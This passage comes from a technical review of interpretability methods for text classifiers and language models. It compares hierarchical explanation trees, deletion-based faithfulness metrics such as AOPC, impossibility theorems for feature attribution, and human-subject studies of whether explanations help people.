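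Murty and colleagues let the early layers read the whole sentence and started blocking attention at the point that best reproduced the correct trees. Both choices could have raised the overlap with grammar, but they are less likely to explain why the overlap grew during training.

The result largely disappeared when encoders were trained to fill in hidden words instead. Only two or three of the five encoders became more tree-like (the paper's caption and text give different counts), and none moved closer to the correct trees. This shows that the same architecture can become grammatical or not, depending on what it has to learn. The datasets were small, however, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a model trained on billions of words.

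Translating a sentence into logic requires knowing who did what to whom, but a model can classify most film reviews without knowing this. That difference helps reconcile Murty and colleagues' findings with Zhang and colleagues' low overlap scores. The trees also describe different things, namely effects on the output in Zhang and colleagues' work and vectors inside the network in Murty and colleagues' work.

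### One formula for several designs

Part of the case for a unified account is mathematical. The LSTM's memory rule, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, looks nothing like attention. But if the memory starts at zero, substituting the rule into itself repeatedly gives

$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} \big(f_t \odot f_{t-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{j+1} \odot i_j\big) \odot g_j$$

An LSTM's memory is a weighted sum over all the words so far, as in an attention layer. Suppose the LSTM reads "not very good" with every input gate at 1, and the forget gate is 0.9 at "very" and 0.5 at "good". In the final memory, "not" then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, "very" has 0.5 and "good" has 1.

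The same substitution works for Mamba, a newer design that carries a memory forward instead of using attention. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, write its memory as $h_i = F_a(c_i) \odot h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$, where $c_i$ mixes the current token with the few before it. They cite Ali and colleagues' finding that Mamba implicitly attends to earlier tokens. They also cite work by Zimerman and colleagues and by Dao and Gu towards a unified view of Mamba and Transformers.

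| Design | Weight on an earlier word | What can change that weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | a softmax share; all shares add up to 1 | any word the position can attend to |
| LSTM | a product of gates between 0 and 1 | the words read so far |
| Mamba | a product of the $F_a$ factors since that word | the word's successors up to the current one |
| Convolution | a fixed filter value, zero outside the window | nothing in the text |

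A shared formula makes it easier to write one decomposition rule for several designs. If we hold the weights fixed, each layer adds up contributions from the words. The formula gives a single description of how these networks move information between positions, but it doesn't explain how "not" reverses "good". Attention weights and LSTM gates are never negative, so they can strengthen or weaken the contribution of "good" but can't reverse it. The reversal is the most important step for negation, and it must come from outside the formula, such as from new material $g_t$ that already depends on earlier words, or from a later layer.

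### Words that compete for attention

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that Transformers differ from other networks in a way that affects explanations. In an additive model, each word has a fixed weight and the output is the sum of the weights. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, "perfect perfect perfect" scores 4.5. Attention instead takes a weighted average, and the average of three identical vectors is that same vector. A Transformer with no information about position would therefore give "perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect" the same score. The paper proves this for any number of layers.

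The proof covers less than the paper's title suggests, because it relies on comparing texts of different lengths. If an explanation replaces words with a padding token that still receives attention, the length stays fixed. A Transformer that attends equally to every position can then represent a sum, since the average of five values is a fifth of their total.

BERT also reads a marker before the first word, which gives it another way to approximate a sum. Suppose the marker has a value of 0 and receives 98 times as much attention as each word. One "perfect" then contributes 1/99 of its value, and two together contribute 2/100, which is almost double. A later layer can scale the result back up.

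The evidence on what trained models do is stronger. Leemann and colleagues generated short texts from ten words, each with a fixed weight, and labelled the texts by an additive rule. Simple fully connected networks learned the rule fairly well. Ordinary Transformers with position information gave nearly constant scores however often "perfect" was repeated, and adding layers didn't help. Long runs of one word would have been rare in the training texts, but the fully connected networks were given the same test.

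To describe this behaviour, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each word a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A word's value is the score it gets alone, and its importance is how much that score counts when other words are present. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could override it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the best competing method. One-number explanations are still useful for ranking words. In a deletion test, Shapley-based scores did as well on average as scores derived from SLALOM.

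Averaging also affects interaction scores. Suppose "great" has a value of 4 and "fine" a value of 2, and they are equally important. Together they score 3, their average, so the measured interaction is 3 − (4 + 2) = −3. A network that adds its inputs would have an interaction of 0. An analyst who compared the two networks by deleting words might conclude that the Transformer treats "great" and "fine" as conflicting, when it only averages them.

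SLALOM has a serious limitation of its own, because it can describe words competing for influence but not one word reversing or strengthening another. It uses a weighted average, which always lies between its smallest and largest values. If "not" scores 0 and "good" scores 2, "not good" must score between 0 and 2, but in the running example it scores −2. SLALOM also can't produce the example's score of 3 for "very good".

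It may also suit some architectures better than others. Leemann and colleagues tested how well its scores identified the words people had marked as relevant in restaurant reviews, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. For BLOOM, a Transformer with 7.1 billion parameters, the values scored 0.74 and the importances 0.71. For a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 0.62 and 0.44. The models also differ in size and training, and agreement with people doesn't establish faithfulness. But one would expect such a drop from a formula designed around softmax.

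### Features that Mamba and a Transformer share

Wang and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They compared Pythia-160M, a small Transformer, with a Mamba model that has 130 million parameters. Both models learned from the same collection of text, the Pile, and split it into the same tokens.

Almost no neurons matched across such different designs, so Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of 24,576. They recorded every feature's activity on a million tokens, and for each Pythia feature they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely.

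They also estimated how good a match one could expect without changing the architecture:

| Features compared with those of Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia, autoencoder trained again | 0.81 |
| Second Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Switching to Mamba lowers the matching score by only 0.02 more than retraining the same Transformer does. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because its 24 layers offer twice as many candidates for each match as Pythia's 12. The matches also occurred at similar relative depths, with a feature in Pythia's layer 4 usually matching one around Mamba's layer 8. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV, another recurrent design, and the results supported the same conclusion.

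This is good evidence for shared features but weaker evidence for shared ways of combining words. The features with correlations near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a particular word, digit or punctuation mark, which is information any model reading the same tokens has in its input. Features that responded to broader themes usually correlated at between 0.3 and 0.8. Those are closer to the higher nodes of a tree, so the agreement is weakest for the features most important to a hierarchical explanation. Some of the drop may be superficial, because two features can respond to the same theme but with different strengths on each example.

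Wang and colleagues also compared the circuits that Mamba and Transformers use to continue a repeated sequence. Language models often do this by finding the sequence's earlier occurrence, as Claude did when it completed "Aunt" with "Sally". The two circuits have a similar structure, but Mamba often writes a token's information into its memory at the next token's position, because of a local convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. Since the two models had the same training text, this difference is more likely to come from the design.

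Because of this delay, replacing the memory update at the position of "Sally" might remove much of that word's information in one model but leave it largely intact in the other. An analyst tracing the word through both models could then conclude that it matters in only one, even though both use it.

### Unified in which sense?

Masking and the trees built from it are "unified" in the sense that the same method runs on every architecture. Methods that use the network's internal states need some adjustment. In an LSTM or a Transformer, each word has its own hidden state at each layer, but a CNN has no such one-to-one match. Li and colleagues therefore define a word's state in a CNN as all the hidden values that the word affects. With a filter three words wide, the state for "very" in "not very good" also contains "not" and "good", so adding noise to it disturbs all three words, and the method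 measures something slightly different from what it measures in an LSTM or a Transformer.

Comparable scores are harder to get. Raw phrase scores depend on the scale of a network's internal values, but correlations, rankings and ratios such as $DI$ do not. A comparison also needs a baseline for how much two networks of the same design differ. Wang and colleagues have one, and without it a correlation of 0.74 would be hard to interpret. Guan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each describe one trained network per design and task, so the gap between an LSTM's F1 of 29 and a Transformer's 23 might be no larger than the gap between two LSTMs trained from different random starts.

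There is no single answer yet to whether the networks combine words in the same way. Recent work on large models shows similarities. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* reports that a few interactions dominate in all the models it covers, and Llama and Mistral failed on negation in much the same way in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 experiments. But all of these models are Transformers, so the results don't show whether other designs behave similarly. Models can also each have a few strong interactions without sharing the same ones, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that these interactions can be unstable even within a single model.

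Researchers could test this directly by combining the controls from Wang and colleagues with the interaction measures from tree-building. They would train two Transformers and two Mamba models on the same text, each from a different random start, and measure interactions in the same sentences, using the same replacement for missing words. If a Transformer's interactions matched Mamba's about as well as they matched the other Transformer's, that would be strong evidence for a common way of combining words. Scoring negations separately would help, because easy agreement on many ordinary phrases could hide a disagreement about how "not" combines with "good".

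## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Nobody can look up the correct tree for a trained network, so researchers test trees indirectly by changing the input or the model and checking whether the result fits the explanation. Agreement with people's phrase scores can't replace these tests, because it measures whether an explanation is plausible to people rather than whether it is faithful to the model.

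### Deleting the top-scored words

The most common test is AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. It deletes the $k$% of words that an explanation scores highest and averages the fall in the predicted class's probability over $N$ texts:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(\hat y_i\mid x_i) - p(\hat y_i\mid \tilde x_i^{(k)})\big]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the class predicted for text $x_i$, and $\tilde x_i^{(k)}$ is the text without those words. The related log-odds score replaces the words with padding and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the text adds 0.45 to the AOPC sum and −0.69 to the log-odds sum. Better explanations have a higher AOPC and a lower log-odds score.

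Chen and colleagues used both measures on SST-2, removing 20% of the words.

| Method | AOPC, LSTM | AOPC, CNN | AOPC, BERT | Log-odds, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | −0.862 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | −0.836 |
| Leave one out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | −0.723 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | −0.186 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.384 | – | – | – |

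HEDGE does best in every comparison, usually by a small margin. But Chen and colleagues used only the bottom level of its tree, where HEDGE scores each word by running the model on that word alone. The results would be the same if HEDGE had joined the words in any other order, so they don't test the tree.

No method can beat leave-one-out on a test that deletes a single word, because leave-one-out chooses its word by running that same test. Chen and colleagues noticed that leave-one-out outperformed HEDGE when they deleted only a few words, and suspected that this was why.

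The running example shows how the ranking can flip. The model classifies "not very good" as negative, with a score of −3. Leave-one-out ranks "not" first and "good" second. Deleting "not" moves the score by 6, the most that any single word can. Deleting both "not" and "good" leaves "very", which scores 0, so the score moves by only 3. HEDGE ranks "not" and "very" equal first, even though its score of 0 for each implies that neither matters. Deleting those two leaves "good", which scores 2, so the score moves by 5 and HEDGE wins the two-word test.

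### LIME's missing points

Ju and colleagues compared their method, HE, with others in a 2022 preprint and changed some of the results in the published 2023 version. In both versions, AOPC is a percentage averaged over two datasets (SST-2 and the inference dataset MNLI), two ways of removing words (deletion and padding), and two shares of words removed (10% and 20%).

| Method | Preprint | Published version |
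|---|---|---|
| HE | 62.8 | 63.6 with masking, 68.5 with LIME |
| LIME | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| HEDGE | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Leave one out | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| ACD | 47.9 | 47.9 |

LIME's result on BERT is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. With 20% of the words deleted from SST-2 reviews, LIME scored 13.4 in Chen and colleagues' paper, 49.7 in the preprint and 55.8 in the published version. The two teams trained their own BERT models and used different parts of SST-2, but those differences can't explain much of the gap, because HEDGE's score fell only from 47.9 to 44.1 and leave-one-out's from 46.4 to 42.0.

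Ju and colleagues' results contradict Chen and colleagues' conclusion that LIME can't fully interpret a network as deep as BERT. The problem seems more likely to be how Chen and colleagues ran LIME on BERT. For example, they may have used too few masked samples, or LIME's words may not have matched BERT's tokens.

The rise from 49.7 to 55.8 probably has a different cause. In the published version, Ju and colleagues ran LIME ten times and kept the best result, to be fair, because they had also kept the best-scoring layer of the LIME-based HE. Choosing the best of ten averages over the whole dataset would probably have produced only a tiny gain, so they may have chosen the best run for each text.

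Either way, the explanations were selected partly by their AOPC scores and then graded on the same metric. This selection may also favour HE, because its layers contain different groups of words, whereas LIME's reruns differ only by sampling noise. The comparison between HE with masking and leave-one-out avoids this problem, and HE still gains 11 points.

### Turning a tree into a list

A deletion test needs a list of words, but a tree contains nested groups of words. The published version of HE sorts all the groups by score and deletes them in that order, skipping any group with more words than remain to be deleted. The preprint divides a group's score equally among its words and uses single-word scores when a group is too large.

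HE's results changed between the two versions, but all eight results for HEDGE and all eight for ACD stayed the same to the last digit. The HEDGE and ACD results may therefore still have been computed with the old rule.

The published rule also leaves much of the tree untested, including the upper nodes, which show how clauses combine. In a 20-word review, 20% is four words, so a group of five or more words can't affect the result.

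Having more groups to choose from can raise AOPC by itself. When Ju and colleagues merged groups at random, the resulting explanations still slightly beat plain word scores on SST-2. They suggest that random groups in a short review often contain a meaningful combination. A tree should therefore beat both a random tree and a list of words, as HE did.

The number of deleted tokens also has to match across types of explanation, because removing the top three pairs of phrases deletes far more text than removing the top three words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* removes the same number of unique tokens for every type. It then counts how often the prediction changes when those tokens are removed and how often it stays the same when only they are kept.

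### Choosing the winner by choosing the test

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju and colleagues argue that a deletion test is itself an attribution method, so using it to evaluate another method measures how similar the two are. They compared three methods on a BERT model for SST-2: leave-one-out, HEDGE, and input marginalization, which replaces a word with likely alternatives. Higher is better in every column.

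| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words with likely ones | Pad low-scored words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalization | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own way of scoring words. The ranking in the deletion column is also the opposite of Chen and colleagues' result on the same task, where HEDGE beat leave-one-out by 0.479 to 0.464. A lead of 0.015 from one trained model is too small to establish which method is better.

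Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should rank explanations this way, which goes a little too far. Deleting several words together is a real experiment on the model, and leave-one-out doesn't give its result. The mistake is to treat one kind of replacement as the standard. If an explanation scores best with deletion, padding and likely substitutes, that can't be just because it resembles one of the tests. Sarpong and Commey also recommend using several metrics, because the method that ranks first on one metric often ranks last on another.

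AOPC is also a poor basis for comparing models. Suppose one model classifies a review as positive because of "great" alone, while another does so if the review contains either "great" or "superb". Deleting the single most important word changes the first model's prediction but not the second's, so even a perfect explanation of the second model would score 0. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model, and proposes a normalised score that takes a lot of computation. Without that correction, HEDGE's scores of 0.494 on the CNN and 0.479 on BERT don't show that it explains the CNN better.

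### Texts the model never saw

A model may perform worse on a review with a fifth of its words missing simply because the text is unlike its training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy by Hooker and colleagues, which removes the top-scored features from the training data, trains a new model and measures the loss of accuracy. The new model has been trained on text with gaps, but it is not the model being explained. If it learns to use "dull" after "boring" is removed, its accuracy may barely fall, even if the original model relied heavily on "boring".

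Madsen and colleagues account for the objection in their definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance (agreement), and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way (validity). Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition by design. A developer could add masked reviews to an ordinary classifier's training data, but this would also change the classifier.

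A model can even be designed to treat masked text differently from real text. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that detects altered inputs and sends them to a separate sub-model, so masking reveals nothing about how the classifier handles real inputs. Ju and colleagues reply that the trick does not fool anyone who inspects the model's structure, and that there is no good reason to use attribution methods without inspecting it.

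For generated text, by contrast, deleting an important part of the prompt may have little effect, because a language model can often produce plausible text from memory. Rezaee and colleagues found that removing the prompt sentences selected as important had a limited effect for every method they compared.

### Shuffling a phrase

Chen and colleagues designed the cohesion score to test whether the words of a phrase work together. They remove the words of the highest-scored phrase and put them back one at a time in random places. The score is the average fall in the predicted class's probability over 100 shuffles. Zhang and colleagues later reimplemented HEDGE and compared it with their interaction trees on SST-2.

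| Model | HEDGE, Chen and colleagues | HEDGE, Zhang and colleagues | Interaction tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.124 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| CNN | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| LSTM | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.036 |

The two results for HEDGE on BERT differ by 0.091, more than twenty times the 0.004 by which the interaction tree beats HEDGE. The models were different, but phrase length could also contribute to the gap. Shuffling eight words disturbs a sentence more than shuffling two, and the score doesn't correct for this. A fairer test would also shuffle a random phrase of the same length and compare how much the model's output falls in each case.

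Chen and colleagues take BERT's high score as a sign that it uses context more than the LSTM does. But the two models score almost the same with interaction trees.

The cohesion score also measures sensitivity to word order, which isn't the same as interaction. In the running example, the model's output depends only on which words are present, so shuffling "not very good" changes nothing and the score is 0, even though "not" and "good" interact strongly. A model that added up word scores but gave later words more weight could get a positive score without any interactions.

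### Logical functions with known groups

Explaining a model whose true groups of inputs are known avoids some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,048 logical functions of 11 binary inputs. Half of the functions use "and" within each group and "or" between groups, and the other half do the reverse. The F1 scores below measure how well each method's tree matched the true groups.

| Method | "And" within groups | "Or" within groups | Average |
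|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction tree | 45.0 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Absolute SHAP interactions | 29.8 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| HEDGE | 46.0 | 0 | 23.0 |
| Random tree | – | – | 13.2 |

The second method merges the neighbours with the largest absolute Shapley interaction.

A score of 45 looks poor but is nearly perfect. Zhang and colleagues point out that 100 is unreachable because a binary tree has to split groups that the function treats as a single unit. We can work out the actual limit. A row of 11 inputs has ten gaps, and cutting or not cutting at each gap gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to form groups, which matches the number of functions in each half. A binary tree over 11 inputs has nine groups, not counting the root and the single inputs. If the function has $g$ true groups of two or more inputs and the tree finds them all, then

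$$F_1 = \frac{2g}{g+9}$$

A perfect tree scores 50 on a function with three true groups, the most common number. Perfect trees average 46.0 over all 1,024 functions, counting zero for the two that have no group to find. HEDGE reaches this limit exactly on the first half, and the interaction trees come within about a point of it on both halves.

HEDGE gets zero on the other half because of the sign of the interactions. The table shows the interaction across each possible first cut for four inputs, all equal to 1, where 0 stands for an absent input.

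| Cut | ($a$ and $b$) or ($c$ and $d$) | ($a$ or $b$) and ($c$ or $d$) |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ from $bcd$ | 0 | 0 |
| $ab$ from $cd$ | −1 | +1 |
| $abc$ from $d$ | 0 | 0 |

"Or" produces negative interactions because either side is enough alone, while "and" produces positive ones because both sides are needed. HEDGE cuts where the interaction is lowest. In the left column, it cuts in the middle, between the true groups. In the right column, the middle has the highest value, so HEDGE cuts inside a group, and that group can then never appear in its tree. Ignoring the sign doesn't solve this, because the interaction between the groups then looks strongest in both columns.

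These functions test the joining rule cleanly but little else; for example, they don't check the score at each node. The true groups also always consist of neighbours, which suits methods that follow the adjacency rule.

Tests with trained models are more realistic, but the model may not have learned the intended answer. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) therefore tests explanations twice, using eight synthetic functions of eight inputs. It first explains each function directly, so any error comes from the explanation method. It then explains models trained on noisy samples of the function. These models can learn interactions that the function doesn't contain, and a faithful explanation should include those interactions.

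For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label. They confirm that the model uses the shortcut, then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. To test a tree-shaped explanation, researchers should plant a pair of words that matters only in combination. Jumelet and Zuidema's bracket networks were a test of this kind.

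### When an explanation should change

When a small change to the input alters an explanation, the model's reasoning may have changed too, though researchers often count the difference against the explanation. Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that first selects about 20% of a review's words and then classifies the review using only those, which makes part of its reasoning visible. They searched for synonym replacements that kept the prediction the same but minimized the overlap between the old and new selections. The two selections had no word in common for 31.8% of SST-2 reviews after they changed 10% of the words, and for 50.5% after they changed 20%.

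Ju and colleagues searched for these worst cases, so ordinary rewording would probably have less effect. Still, a faithful explanation of those reviews would have to change.

The same argument weakens the evidence from handwritten digits altered to fool the network. Because ACD's explanations stayed stable under these alterations, Singh and colleagues conclude that ACD captures fundamental features of the image and ignores spurious noise. But if the noise caused the network's mistake, a faithful explanation should include it.

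A test by Adebayo and colleagues checks whether an explanation changes when the model does. It replaces the trained weights with random ones and repeats the explanation. If the result looks much the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular way of drawing heat maps for images, failed this test. For trees, the test would catch shapes that come from grammar or from how a program breaks ties. Sarpong and Commey note that passing is a weak requirement, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still be uninformative.

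### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the features don't interact, it gives each one the score it would get on its own. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

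The theorem imagines a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Specificity is the worst-case chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For any sufficiently flexible class of models,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

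A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The underlying problem is that models that behave differently can have the same Shapley values. In the running example, the values are −2.67 for "not" and −0.17 each for "very" and "good". A model that adds those three numbers has the same Shapley values and the same total, −3. But removing "good" raises the score by 3 in the original model and by 0.17 in the additive one.

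The theorem describes the worst case over a whole class of models, so a particular trained network may behave better. It also requires inputs that can take more than a few values, so it applies better to asking what happens when "decent" replaces "good" than to asking whether "good" is present. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on tabular data and images, but not text, and found that Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did better on the tabular data.

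Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model many times to find out. A tree built by masking partly does this, because each score directly measures the effect of removing a particular phrase by running the model without it. The theorem gives a reason not to use that score to guess the effect of other changes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof has been checked in the formal language Lean. If two words nearly always occur together, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking faithful to each model must then change between them, unless it leaves the two words unranked. This matters for claims about what models trained on a given dataset generally rely on, but it doesn't prevent a tree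 from being faithful to one particular model.

### Predicting new inputs

A more direct test uses the explanation to predict the model's output on inputs that were not used to build the explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe one version, infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in output. Kang and colleagues similarly measured how well SPEX predicted the scores of randomly masked texts.

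The same idea can rank trees. The predicted score of a subset of words is the sum of its words' scores and the interactions at all nodes whose words are all in the subset. In the running example, each possible tree omits two of the three pairs, and the test is how well the tree predicts the scores of those two pairs.

| First join | Predictions for the omitted pairs | Actual scores | Total squared error |
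|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | very good 2; not very 0 | 3; 0 | 1 |
| very, good | not good 2; not very 0 | −2; 0 | 16 |
| not, very | not good 2; very good 2 | −2; 3 | 17 |

The scores in all three trees are correct for this model, but two of the trees are poor guides to what it does with "not good". The test still depends on what replaces the missing words, and its inputs should include small edits to the real sentence as well as versions with many words removed.

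An explanation should predict the direction of an effect as well as its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared Shapley-based scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26 to 0.28. However, the scores for a linear classifier had almost no correlation with the direction of the effects (−0.05), while the classifier's own weights correlated with direction at 0.41. A tree with the same fault could correctly show that a phrase matters but be wrong about whether it helps or hurts.

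### Checking a tree

Someone who has built a tree for a single decision can check it with a modest number of extra runs:

1. Write down which output the scores measure, what replaces a missing word and how the program breaks ties.
2. Rebuild the tree with a different replacement, with the opposite class as the target and, if the method samples, with a new random seed. Trust only the joins that survive.
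3. Rebuild it with the model's weights randomised. If the shape stays the same, it doesn't come from training.
4. Predict the scores of 50 or so altered sentences that played no part in building the tree, including some with only one or two words changed. Compare the errors with those of plain word scores and of several random trees.
5. For any join that matters to the conclusion, run the model with both parts, with each part alone and with neither. Then try a natural rewording, such as "very good" or "not very bad" for "not very good", and check that the output moves in the direction the tree implies.
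6. Before relying on the method for many texts, train a copy of the model on data in which two particular words decide the label only when they occur together. Confirm that the copy uses the pair, and check that the method joins those words early and shows a strong interaction between them.

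## Testing whether the explanations help people

A tree can pass every check against the model and still be useless to the person reading it. To test whether explanations help, researchers have asked people to pick the better of two models, to say which explanation makes them trust a model most, or to predict a model's output. An explanation can score well on one of these tests and badly on another.

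### Picking the more accurate model

To test ACD, Singh and colleagues recruited eleven graduate students at their own university who had all taken a machine learning class. They made a weaker copy of each of three trained models by shuffling some of the model's weights. For each question, the students saw explanations of the predictions that a model and its weaker copy made for two inputs, and had to say which model was more accurate overall. Each model was right about a different one of the two inputs, so counting correct answers didn't help.

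They did this with ACD's trees, CD scores without a tree, integrated gradients and occlusion. In a separate task, they ranked the four kinds of explanation by how much each made them trust the accurate model.

| Data | Accuracy, original and weakened model | Picking the better model | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST reviews | 85.8%, 79.8% | Only ACD and CD beat chance | ACD ahead of all three |
| MNIST digits | 97.7%, 79.6% | All four methods similar | ACD clearly ahead of occlusion only |
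| ImageNet photographs | 42.8%, 32.3% | Only ACD beat chance | ACD ahead of all three |

On text, ACD helped students pick the right model significantly more often than integrated gradients and occlusion did, but not significantly more often than CD. The students still trusted ACD significantly more than CD, so the tree increased their trust without measurably improving their choices. On ImageNet, ACD's leads in helping students pick the right model were only suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15.

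The study was too small to rule out a benefit from the tree. For each method, eleven students answered three questions about text, and about 22 of those 33 answers would have to be correct to beat chance at the usual 5% level. Every student also saw the same examples, so a different choice of reviews might have changed the result.

Picking a model is still a good task, because an explanation that ignored the weights would look the same for both models, and people could only guess. But shuffled weights are an unusual fault, and someone choosing between two properly trained models has to spot subtler differences.

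### Trust

Jin and colleagues used only the trust question. People ranked four visualisations of the same prediction from 4 (best) to 1. For BERT on SST-2, SOC ranked significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For an LSTM on the relation task TACRED, SCD ranked highest, significantly above CD and direct feed (p < 10⁻⁶). The paper doesn't give the number of raters, so it's hard to know how far these results generalise.

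All four methods in the SST-2 comparison coloured the phrases of the grammatical tree that comes with the dataset. The raters were therefore comparing scores on the same tree, so the results also don't show how to build one. On TACRED, a clustering algorithm built the trees.

A bigger problem is that people can trust a wrong explanation more than a correct one. The tree in which "not" reverses "very good" would be false for a model that only adds up word scores, but people would probably trust it more than the true account, and so rank it higher, because it makes the model look as if it understands negation.

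The ACD study made this harder to detect by showing only correct predictions in the trust task, so more trust was always the appropriate response. A helpful explanation should lower trust when the model is wrong, or right for a bad reason, and the study could not show whether ACD did that. When Singh and colleagues described the experiment again in 2021, as a "reality check" on ACD, they reported the model-choice task and left out the trust ranking.

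### Guessing from one phrase

Chen and colleagues showed film reviews from IMDB to each of nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each review came with the word or phrase that an explanation method had scored highest. The workers guessed whether the model had called the review positive or negative, or answered "N/A" if they couldn't tell. The table shows how often their guesses matched the LSTM's predictions on 100 reviews.

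| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave one out | 0.82 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.78 |
| L-Shapley | 0.75 |
| C-Shapley | 0.73 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

L-Shapley, C-Shapley and KernelSHAP are faster approximations to Shapley values. HEDGE leads LIME by four reviews, which could easily be chance, but its lead over ACD is too large for that.

The participants saw one phrase of at most five words rather than a whole tree, because Chen and colleagues found that HEDGE and ACD can pick very long phrases, which are awkward to show. So the result concerns HEDGE's method of scoring short phrases, and we can't conclude from it whether seeing how the phrases combine would have helped.

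The phrase also reveals the model's prediction, because HEDGE's top phrase is the one that the model, given only that phrase, assigns most strongly to the predicted class. A method that returned "good" for every positive prediction and "bad" for every negative one would score very well on this test without explaining any of the predictions.

The workers could also read the review. The LSTM classified 87% of IMDB reviews correctly, so a careful reader who ignored the phrase and judged only the review would agree with the model about 87% of the time, barely below HEDGE's 0.89.

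The results for other models suggest that the workers did use the phrases, though the phrases didn't always help. With HEDGE's phrases, agreement was 0.84 for the CNN and 0.75 for BERT. BERT was the most accurate of the three models (the paper gives its IMDB accuracy as 0.93 in one place and 0.97 in another), so ignoring the phrases would have produced the highest agreement for BERT. Chen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That's possible, but BERT's predictions may also depend on more of the review, in which case a five-word limit would hurt its explanations most.

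### Predicting outputs without the giveaway

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a stricter test to avoid these problems. It measures simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave more than 2,100 responses.

In one version, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. The new inputs had no explanations, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answers. In the other version, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited copy, before and after seeing an explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal balanced the model's right and wrong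 predictions, so knowing the true label didn't help students predict the model's output.

The table shows the change in accuracy after students saw the explanations, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The starting accuracy was 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on census records, where the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
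| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly fixes the prediction) | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype (the most similar known case) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the prediction) | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

No method clearly helped on text. The confidence intervals are wide, and LIME's effect could be anywhere from an eight-point loss to a ten-point gain. When Hase and Bansal pooled the text and census data, prototypes improved people's predictions about edited inputs by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). But of the twenty comparisons, only that one and LIME's gain on census records reached the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

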